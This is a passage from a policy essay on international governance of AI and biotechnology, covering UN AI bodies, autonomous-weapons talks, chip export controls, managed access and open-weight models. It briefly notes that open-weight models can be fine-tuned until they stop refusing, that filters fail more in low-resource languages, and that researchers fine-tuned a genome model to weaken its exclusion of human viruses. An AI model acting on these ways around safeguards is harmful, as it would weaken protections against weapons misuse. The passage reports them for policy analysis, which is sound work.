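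Bencini, who presided over the 2022 review conference, still expected agreement when he spoke in August. He called the two mechanisms the first step towards a firmer institution for the treaty. But he warned that if members failed to agree, they would return to where they stood in 2021, before they had agreed to negotiate, because they would not repeat the past four years of work. He had an interest in protecting an agreement he had helped to make, but he was speaking on his last working day in Geneva and so had nothing left to bargain for.

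Guthrie also doubts that the 2027 review conference could produce much if the Working Group fails, since many governments would not want to spend another four years on talks that might end without agreement. The Geneva Protocol, which some delegates have in mind as an alternative, bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would be a poor basis for a body that reviews peaceful research before anyone has misused it.

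Academies could carry on that kind of review without the treaty. The Trieste meeting needed no government's consent, and with funding, the InterAcademy Partnership could hold one every year on a narrower question. Its experts would be freer to reach unwelcome conclusions than members of a committee nominated by governments. But BWC members would have no duty to discuss the experts' reports, and a small delegation with one overworked diplomat might never read them.

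## Separating civil AI from military AI at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created a scientific body for AI with a single resolution in August 2025, while BWC members were still negotiating over theirs. The AI body's 40 experts published their first report the following July. They could start quickly partly because governments had agreed in advance that the body would not study weapons.

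Governments discuss military AI elsewhere, at summits that began in The Hague in 2023, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, and at talks in Geneva on weapons that choose their own targets. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty also separate the two subjects by leaving out national defence. But a good deal of software moves easily between farms, hospitals and armies, and the forums that discuss its civil uses do not cover its military ones.

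### Two bodies for civil AI

Resolution 79/325 set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses published evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments discuss policy with scientists, companies and campaigners. An advisory group that Secretary-General Guterres appointed in 2023 had proposed both. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in May 2027. Fudan University's commentary *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN estimate that 118 countries had taken no part in any influential international process on AI. That helps explain why so many governments wanted a forum open to everyone.

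The resolution confines both bodies to "the non-military domain", which keeps the military uses of AI out of their work (quoted in Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2, with two abstentions, to appoint the Panel's members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate said that the Panel exceeded the UN's authority. Leaving out weapons had therefore not satisfied the United States, which objected to any UN role in governing AI.

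Two Americans sit on the Panel anyway. Its members come from 37 countries, with two each from China and Germany and one each from Russia, Iran and Israel. According to the United Nations (2026), the members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution.

The Panel makes no recommendations either. Yoshua Bengio, one of its two chairs, told reporters at the launch that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the Panel's ability to present evidence. The other chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said the lack of recommendations made the report usable in both Washington and Beijing. When a reporter asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to test new models before their release, both replied that making proposals was not their job, according to a United Nations transcript.

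### The Panel's first report

The members wrote their report in about six weeks, and its figures run only to May 2026. No member has to endorse every point. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from very different places could agree only on claims with strong evidence. That description fits most consensus texts, and it means readers cannot tell which stronger claims the members considered and dropped.

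The Panel discusses hacking more than any other kind of deliberate misuse. Its main example is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding software flaws, which attackers could use to break in. Within weeks of testing, models of this kind had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of such models, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

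An army could do the same, but the Panel writes mainly about criminals and other private actors. It can evidently study a technology with military uses as long as it does not discuss those uses.

The Panel is much less sure about biology. It lists the malicious use of chemical and biological technology by non-state actors among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It writes that studies show AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The claim about expertise is rather firm given the weak results of the Boston trial of novices, and the Panel's uncertainty about the extent of the risk reflects the evidence better.

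There is even less evidence on states, because the Panel did not look for any. It considers chemical and biological misuse outside its mandate wherever the military is involved, so it would not examine a government laboratory that used a biological design tool to adapt a virus for war. The OPCW's scientists can advise on new poisons, but advice on viruses and bacteria would fall to the BWC's proposed science advisory mechanism.

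The Panel may have read its mandate more strictly than it had to. A study of what protein-design software can do is no more a study of military AI than a study of hacking tools is. Still, a new body with members from Russia, Israel, Iran and the United States had good reason to be careful in its first year.

### Summits and resolutions on military AI

In February 2023 the Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), with South Korea as co-host. These summits cover far more than autonomous weapons. An army might use AI to sort intelligence, plan fuel deliveries or suggest targets to an officer, and most of these uses have no other international forum.

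| Summit | Endorsed the final text | Did not endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel, which attended, and Russia, which the hosts had not invited |
| Seoul, 2024 | 61 states, including the United States | China |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China |

None of the texts is binding. In Seoul, governments agreed that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that AI should not help anyone to spread weapons of mass destruction. The second point, a single sentence, is one of the few places where a military AI forum has touched on biology. The principles proposed in A Coruña included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and proper testing. Most armies would say they already do these things, so the loss of support is harder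 to explain by the content of the principles. Some delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies.

The General Assembly reaches more governments than the summits do. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved a broad resolution on AI in the military domain by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United Nations reported that a narrower text, on the risks of using AI in nuclear weapons command systems, passed by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. France joined the United States and Russia in voting against it. States can more easily support a resolution about military AI in general than one about a particular weapon, especially if they own that weapon.

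### Weapons that select their own targets

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are the only part of the military track that might produce a treaty. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. An A News explainer notes that many military drones are not autonomous in this sense, and that an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

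The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and a few other weapons. Like the BWC, it works by consensus. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (mandate reprinted in United Nations, 2025). This allowed delegates to work on a text without first deciding whether it would be legally binding.

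#### The September text

The group met for 30 days over three years. On the last evening, Friday 4 September 2026, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to stop the clock so that delegates could finish, and they adopted a report by consensus. He described its contents to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript made by speech recognition. The agreed elements cover:

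- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system
- confirmation that the existing laws of war apply to these systems
- a requirement for control and human judgment, so that their use complies with those laws
- measures to reduce risk while a system is in development and in use
- responsibility and accountability

The description defines weapons by capability. According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegates that the words "is capable of" governed the whole paragraph, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on what a system was designed for. The BWC and the CWC, by contrast, ban things by purpose. Capability is easier for an outsider to test, since an engineer can examine what a weapon does without knowing what its owner intends. But the description only identifies the weapons under discussion and does not prohibit them.

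He also explained that the description covers a weapon if soldiers give it only a category of target, such as any vehicle of a certain type, and the weapon selects which ones to attack. It apparently does not cover a weapon that attacks a particular group of targets the soldiers have picked out themselves, such as one formation of vehicles.

Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes to the draft report at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Panama said the report lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgment. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new obligations, did not require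 constant human control, and would not force anyone to share source code or training data.

#### Four positions

Supporters of a treaty want to turn these elements into law. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them CCW members. Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion would settle nothing.

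The International Committee of the Red Cross, a guardian of the laws of war, also wants a treaty. In August the ICRC (2026) asked for additions to the draft, including a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would also ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. That limit would exclude lorries and bridges, which become lawful targets only because of how someone is using them.

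Georgia Haines, one of its legal advisers, explained the reasoning in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, a report from the American network NPR. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is wounded or surrendering, and she doubts that a machine can recognise injury or surrender from the context as a person would.

Russia says that international law already applies in full to autonomous weapons and that it has heard no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also told the September meeting that they could reduce the harm done in war. That may be true of some of them. A system that shoots down missiles over the sea is unlikely to encounter a surrendering soldier, while a drone that targets people in a town could encounter several. Unlike Russia's position, the ICRC's proposal takes account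 of this difference.

The United States also opposes binding rules, but it took a more active part in the drafting. Its delegate praised the description of the weapons and the paragraphs on human judgment, and asked for a mandate of several years, subgroups on technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. By November, the United States was proposing five years to write non-binding guidelines, according to NPR.

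All four accept that the laws of war apply, but they disagree over whether each army should decide for itself how much human control is enough. A text that lets each army decide would change very little.

#### The October vote and the November mandate

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and support has hardly moved.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
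| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Disarmament committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The request has become stronger, though. The UN General Assembly's 2025 text asked CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", while the 2026 text called for negotiations. Keeping 163 votes for a bigger demand is respectable, but the opponents matter more than their number suggests. The United States, which had not voted against in 2024, did so in October 2026 along with Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained.

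The CCW review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning because it objected to the presence of observers, including the EU and campaign groups. Much of the week's bargaining then took place in private. On the last day, the delegation from Egypt, which has not joined the convention, shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of non-members, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*.

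Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed to negotiate a new protocol within a year, Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* reported. On 21 November, the conference agreed to a weaker plan, under which the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 trying to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and is to recommend its legal form in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding treaty was "still open", according to A News. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

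Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador and chair of the BWC Working Group, said in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* that "diplomats are very slow."

The new mandate still improves on the old one, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself rather than list its elements. Governments could adopt a good text unchanged, either as a treaty or as guidelines. But Russia, or any other delegation, can object to the text and then object again to making it binding. A delegation that expects only guidelines also has less reason to fight over the wording, which might make the drafting easier and the result less valuable.

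Reporters disagree about where France and Germany stand. NPR counted them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while *The Guardian*, according to the Romanian summary, placed them with Britain, Japan and others that preferred a non-binding agreement. Either account is understandable, since France had said in September that it could support treaty negotiations but would work with everyone on a mandate that all could accept. According to the same summary, China said it supported a new protocol or was ready to consider one, a month after abstaining in New York.

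States that lose patience could leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could start such talks through the General Assembly. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but did reduce its stockpiles, so a treaty can influence a country that stays out. However, The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* noted in March that several European members had recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. South Africa wants binding rules but asked others not to move the talks, because the CCW includes the states with the most advanced weapons.

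### A model for maize and lorries

To see how the two tracks would treat the same piece of software, suppose a company trains an image-recognition model to find diseased maize in drone pictures, and an agriculture ministry uses it to estimate the harvest. An army then buys the model and retrains it on pictures of military vehicles, leaving most of the software unchanged.

| Use of the model | Relevant forum | What the forum can do |
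|---|---|---|
| A ministry surveys its crops | The Panel and the Global Dialogue | Assess evidence and compare policies |
| An officer uses it to find vehicles, then decides whether to attack | REAIM summits and the disarmament committee | Agree on voluntary principles and pass resolutions |
| A drone finds a vehicle and attacks it without approval | The CCW expert group | Draft rules for such weapons |
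| The company sells the model abroad | The exporting government | Grant or refuse a licence, if its rules cover the model |

The Panel could study the first use, and it has already praised AI systems that track food security in more than 90 countries in its report. Once the army takes over, the Panel has to stop, even if it has learned something the army needs to know. Suppose the ministry found that the model makes many more mistakes at dusk. Those mistakes would lead to a poor estimate of the harvest when the model is used on a field, but might lead to an attack on a tractor when it is used on a drone.

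The CCW group would not examine the model either. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components. The model is only a component, and becomes relevant when someone connects it to a weapon that can act on the model's output. Even then, the group would discuss such weapons in general, because it has no inspectors and no right to test anything.

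The army's own lawyers would carry out the examination. Under the laws of war, many states must check whether a new weapon is legal before they use it, and the September text includes such reviews. But delegates could not agree on when a state must repeat the review after modifying a system, a gap that both France and the United States pointed out. Retraining a crop model to recognise lorries is a large modification, and so is retraining it again when the enemy changes its lorries. The company might also tell a reviewer who asks for the original training data that it is a trade secret, an interest that Türkiye was careful to protect.

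So no international body would examine the model itself, though several could discuss a use of it. The people who knew most about its errors would be in a different forum from the people deciding whether to trust it with a weapon.

### What the separation achieves

The best argument for separating civil and military AI is that governments might not have accepted a single body for both. Russia has told the CCW that discussing autonomous weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive, and India and South Korea have warned against parallel sets of rules. If the General Assembly had asked the Panel to study weapons, some of these states would probably have opposed it, and the resolution might not have passed without a vote. The dispute would then have delayed a report on AI in farming, schools and hospitals for the 118 countries outside other AI processes.

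Separation also helps the scientists. A Chinese and an American member can probably agree on how often a model misreads a picture. If their report also covered targeting, their governments would watch what they wrote more closely, and some good candidates might refuse to serve. India's concern in the CCW that rules on weapons might hold back peaceful research also has less force when a separate body handles peaceful uses.

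These reasons for keeping weapons out of the Panel's mandate do not justify the absence of a separate scientific panel on military AI. The CCW group relies on the experts that governments bring, and a small delegation may bring only a diplomat. When a wealthy army claims that its system is reliable, few other delegations can check.

The OPCW can cover both the civil and military sides of chemistry because CWC members have already agreed on what they ban. Governments have no such agreement on military AI, so a scientific body covering both civil and military AI would have to describe the risks of weapons that some of its members' governments are determined to keep.

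A smaller step would be easier. The Panel can publish short briefs on particular subjects, and one on how image recognition fails in bad light, smoke or unfamiliar terrain would be entirely civilian. A CCW delegate could still read it aloud in Geneva. The expert group, which has two years under its new mandate, could also invite scientists to speak in a personal capacity, though Russia's objection to observers suggests that even this would need some bargaining.

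### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China do not need to separate civil AI from military AI when they talk to each other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides were due to talk again by November.

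Trump and Xi met again during the week of the CCW conference, at a summit of Pacific economies. American delegates said in Geneva that the two leaders had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to the Romanian and Ukrainian summaries of *The Guardian*'s report. It is unclear whether this counted as a session of the new dialogue, or whether the leaders agreed on anything. The United States still declined to accept a binding treaty that week.

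Bilateral talks let the United States and China act without persuading 126 other CCW members, and by the Panel's figures the two countries hold about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. An incident channel between them could be useful within hours if one country's software did something alarming to the other's networks. But neither has promised to publish what it learns, and the other 191 UN members are not included in the talks. Many of those members use American or Chinese models on farms and in hospitals, and some will have to defend themselves against drones that run on similar software.

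## Who may use advanced AI and biological data

A hospital in Ghana that wants software to read X-rays needs a trained model, a computer to run it on, and staff who can tell when it is wrong. Foreign companies and governments control much of this, but they cannot confine the technology to peaceful work, and they disagree about who may use it. Some restrict access because an army could use the same chips and a criminal could misuse some of the same models. Others offer to share through UN programmes, training schemes and joint laboratories.

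The same government often both restricts and promotes access to advanced technology. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export licensing office, BIS (2026), announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips and, in the same press release, promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology".

### Four things called equitable access

Diplomats who ask for equitable access to AI may want any of four things. The first is computing power, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. The second is the use of models, either over the internet or as files to run in their own countries. The third is skills, so that their own engineers can adapt a model and find its mistakes. The fourth is a say in the rules other governments and companies set for who gets chips, models and training.

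People in a country can have access to AI tools even if the country lacks the computing power to develop them or a national AI strategy. Over a billion people use chatbots every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but the United States and China hold most of the computing power. Institutions in those two countries produced 94 notable models in 2025, while the rest of the world produced 13. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

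In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The Panel notes that an existing network of clinics made sure patients received treatment afterwards. A country with the software but no eye doctors could identify people at risk of blindness but could not treat them.

### Chips to buy and chips to rent

The United States first restricted advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). Sellers needed a licence to ship the fastest ones to China, and officials normally refused to grant one. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, made slightly slower versions for Chinese customers, and BIS tightened the limits a year later. Since 2023 the licence requirement has also covered Chinese-owned companies in other countries, and BIS has issued a reminder of this (Quartz, 2026).

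In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted the world's countries into three tiers for buying chips. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, and countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. All other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, faced a cap, whether or not anyone had accused them of passing chips on. Companies and allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

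Meanwhile, US policy on China loosened. In December 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best, under an arrangement that would pay the US government 25% (Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). Since January 2026, officials have judged each license application separately instead of presuming refusal. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product.

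According to BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that these sales would strengthen American technology. He presumably meant that Chinese engineers who rely on Nvidia have less reason to buy from its Chinese rivals. This is as much a commercial argument as a security one. A 25% payment does not make a chip safer to sell, so the policy only makes sense if officials think an older chip gives China limited help.

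The change has produced little trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had halted H200 sales to China (International Business Times, *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*). Trump now wants to sell China only "older chips". He conceded, however, that China would make its own if it could not buy them (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026).

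#### The limit on renting

A company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent access to them abroad. A Chinese developer, for example, could send its data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there without any chip entering China. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier that knows a data centre will provide too much computing power to companies based in China or about twenty other restricted countries needs a licence to send advanced chips there, wherever in the world the centre is.

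The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 16,000 units, so the limit equals about 750 of these chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, which it takes from TechCrunch.

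The limit would restrict anyone training one of the largest general models, but it would be less effective for biological models. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, one of the genome models used in the bacteriophage experiment, on about 2,000 H100s over several months. A customer who rented 750 would stay within the limit and could, in principle, train a similar model in less than three times the time.

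Officials look at where a customer is headquartered, regardless of what it wants to compute, but the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products and posts. A large Chinese shopping site can therefore rent computing power more easily than a Chinese company that needs the same amount to look for cancer drugs.

#### Who bears the cost

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think chips sent there are unusually likely to end up in China. Exports to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters report their shipments.

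Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that the rule will affect anyone who wants to own chips, including telephone companies, research institutes and governments building national AI systems. He expects new projects to be delayed by months, partly because lenders wait until they know when the chips will arrive. Customers who rent from an American cloud company will notice much less. So a Thai university can still use advanced chips, but more often by renting them from an American company, which can end the arrangement.

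Some of the affected governments are cooperating. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a repost of news reports. Nvidia had recorded 22% of its chip revenue as sales to Singapore, but users in the country had only about 1% of the chips. Wong was more worried about that small share than about losing the transit trade. Like nuclear agreements, his offer exchanges inspection for access, but it involves only two governments, and no international agency decides what counts as a fair inspection.

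Malaysia told its data centres to comply with US AI chip rules. The country has attracted nearly 100 billion dollars of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and many of those centres would have little use without American chips. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China threatened countermeasures.

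American officials have some reason to single out these countries. Hendrichs notes that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years passed through Southeast Asia, and Indonesia has no dedicated export control law. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*, American officials will consider how well each country enforces its own controls when they decide on applications. This gives Indonesia a way to improve its position, which the 2025 tiers hardly did. However, a research institute in Jakarta depends on the government to pass such a law and will wait for its chips in the meantime.

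### Models for approved users

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers keeps the model, whereas the seller of a fermenter hands over the equipment. The AI company can therefore give different customers access to different functions, an arrangement called managed access.

Ordinary customers get a version of the AI with filters that block dangerous requests. A customer who wants more access has to tell the company who she is, where she works and what she is working on. If the company approves, it loosens the filters on her account and keeps a record of her requests. It can close the account if it sees something alarming.

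OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limits the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios. Programmers need the same hacking skills to find and fix flaws, so there is a good argument for giving software makers and banks access first.

The argument depends on who is in the first group. A company in California can easily check a large American bank, but will find it harder to check a three-person security team at a Bolivian hospital. The hospital may run the same flawed software and would be among the last to get help finding the flaws.

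The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) proposes managed access for biology, with stricter checks for riskier capabilities and monitoring for unusual use. A student who asks how to keep skin cells alive would need no approval, while a researcher who wants to predict how a virus might evade vaccines probably would. The proposal followed a meeting in Washington of more than 50 specialists, who thought controls on models were necessary but not enough, because a determined person can switch between tools. They also wanted companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

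Filters fail fairly often, even on a company's own servers. The UN Panel describes developers' ability to limit misuse of closed models as "maximum but currently insufficient". It also reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training text than in English. A company that tests its filters mainly in English therefore protects speakers of Hausa or Quechua less, including victims of fraud in those languages.

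Companies also exclude customers by country. In 2024, OpenAI blocked developers in China from using its API. The following year, Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by entities in China or other countries it does not serve. For exports of equipment such as fermenters, a government would normally make such a decision, and the exporter could appeal against it in court.

The American government had planned to make more of these decisions itself. The January 2025 rule would have required a licence to export the weights of some of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. The November 2026 rule removed this licence requirement, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Washington therefore licenses the chips a company uses to train a model, but mostly leaves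 the company to decide who may use the model.

### Models that anyone can download

Managed access stops working when a model of similar ability is free to download. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see who is using it or cut off their access. A user can train the model further on new examples until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The Panel rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse of such a model as "almost none".

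A company can therefore hold back a capability only until an open-weight model matches it. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open-weight models, were about seven months behind American ones. Closed models were still ahead in September 2026. Both estimates average over many tests, so the gap may be wider for a particular skill.

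A delay of three to seven months is valuable in computer security, since programmers can often repair a flaw within days. It is much less valuable in biology, because a new vaccine usually takes longer than that to develop and produce, and it can't be distributed electronically like a software update.

The features of freely downloadable AI models that worry security officials can appeal to poorer countries. A health ministry can run such a model while keeping patients' records on its own computers, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Local engineers can adapt the model to languages that foreign companies neglect. More than 7,000 languages exist, and the Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 already have the speakers, data and technology needed for AI to include them. The ministry still needs chips to run the model, so export controls can reduce these benefits.

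A worldwide ban on open-weight models would require the agreement of China, whose companies win foreign users by publishing them. It would also take useful software away from people who have done nothing wrong. A more realistic course is for developers to test each model before publication and withhold the few that would seriously help someone make a weapon. Testers will sometimes be wrong, and a model cannot be recalled once it is published, which is a reason to test more thoroughly in biology than in most other subjects.

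### Missing viruses

Biologists can also leave dangerous data out of a model's training. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants, so the model was poor at predicting the sequences of human viruses. Researchers still used it to design bacteriophages.

In 2025 James Black and colleagues tested whether this protection would hold once anyone could download the model. They trained Evo 2 further on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. This made the model better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It could also identify mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape immunity, but it scored only about 0.6, where guessing would score 0.5. The protection was therefore easy to weaken, but the altered model was still not much use.

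Anyone who wants to restore the missing data can find it in public databases. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes three linked ones in the United States, Europe and Japan, which store viral genomes with details such as the host, place and date. Public health laboratories use them to track outbreaks, and closing them would slow that work without recovering the copies people already have.

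Tiered access makes most sense for data that nobody has published yet. In *Science* in February 2026, a group of researchers proposed five "Biosecurity Data Levels". Most biological data would stay open to everyone. At the highest levels, only approved users could work with the data, and only on secure computers. The main concern is data from experiments that measure how changes to a virus affect its behaviour, because a model can learn more from these results than from genomes alone.

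Vaccine researchers want the same measurements, so they would bear much of the burden. A university with its own secure computers and a lawyer to fill in the forms could probably meet the requirements. A small institute might study something else instead.

Tiered access could also revive Indonesia's complaint about bird flu. A country might send a virus abroad for study and then find that its own scientists need a foreign committee's permission to see the results. Offering countries that supply samples seats on that committee and guaranteed access for a named laboratory would help. Without such a promise, a health minister would have good reason not to share the next virus.

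Some limits on biological data depend on the user's country. Since April 2025 the NIH has barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled databases, which mainly hold human genetic and medical information. The rule is meant to protect Americans' data. The Belfer Center raises a further concern, that a weapon aimed at a genetic group is feasible, though technically difficult. That threat is speculative, but the rule already prevents cancer researchers in Cuba from using some of the best data on cancer.

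### What each restriction takes away

Negotiators often argue about "access" as a whole, although chip controls, managed access and limits on data affect different parts of it.

| | Chip controls | Managed access | Limits on biological data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Harder to own chips, though many users can still rent them | Little effect | Little effect |
| Models | Harder to train a national model or run a large one at home | Fewer functions for unapproved users | Weaker biology models, or approval needed to use the best data |
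| Skills | Less practice with large systems | Less practice with the strongest tools | Less practice with the restricted data |
| A say in the rules | The exporting government decides | The company decides | A model's developer, a database or a national agency decides |

A gift can improve one row of the table without changing the others. If an American company gave every university in Kenya a free account, Kenyan students could use a model and might gain some skills. But Kenya would own no more chips than before and would have no vote if the company changed its terms.

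### Offers to share

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. The United States co-sponsored it, a few months after China supported an American resolution on safe AI. Both resolutions covered only civil uses. The Chinese one called for training, joint research, and a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China can cite that phrase against export controls on chips, but the United States could accept it because it does not require any country or company to sell them.

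Capacity and open models were on the agenda of the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. The Panel's report, which went to governments for that meeting, mentions joint doctoral programmes, cloud computing credits and regional AI testing centres as ways to narrow the gap. It also says money from several sources, including a Global Fund on AI proposed by Secretary-General Guterres, may help. Guterres urged governments not to wait, since they will have less say as AI advances without shared rules (IPS, *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*, 2026).

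He has suggested a target of 3 billion dollars for the fund. That would pay for a lot of training but only about a tenth of one of the largest data centres. The fund would do better to spend most of its money on people and rent the machines, even though renting makes a country dependent on their owner. Its value would also depend on how fast AI improves. Bengio told reporters that other countries would have more time to catch up if progress levelled off, whereas continued rapid progress would leave a modest fund further behind every year.

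In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Developing countries already use Chinese open-weight models, which makes the proposal more credible. But China is short of advanced chips, so it can share software more easily than computing power. Members might also have little influence over an organization headquartered in China.

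The Trump administration published its own plan in the same week, to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries. Both offers would give a developing country useful technology and make it more dependent on the supplier. A government that can choose between them has some bargaining power, but could lose it if one supplier makes it promise not to use the other's equipment.

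Some smaller schemes already share computing power. Switzerland and its partners launched the ICAIN network in 2024 to give researchers, particularly in Africa, time on European supercomputers. India's government rents chips to universities and start-ups at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. Neither scheme would let a country train a rival to the largest American models, but most hospitals and farms don't need one. Schemes that also lend experts, as the OPCW's scientists recommended with twinning, would leave recipients with some skills after the subsidy ends.

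### A CERN for AI

A more ambitious proposal is for governments to build a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Members pay according to national income, and each has one vote on the council. A researcher from a small member state can therefore use the same collider as a German physicist, learn from the people who run it, and have her government vote on what to build next. CERN provides most of what people mean by equitable access, though mainly to its members.

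CERN's convention says that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. These two rules support each other at CERN because colliding protons has little military use. The physicists can therefore publish everything, so no member needs to fear that another is gaining a secret advantage.

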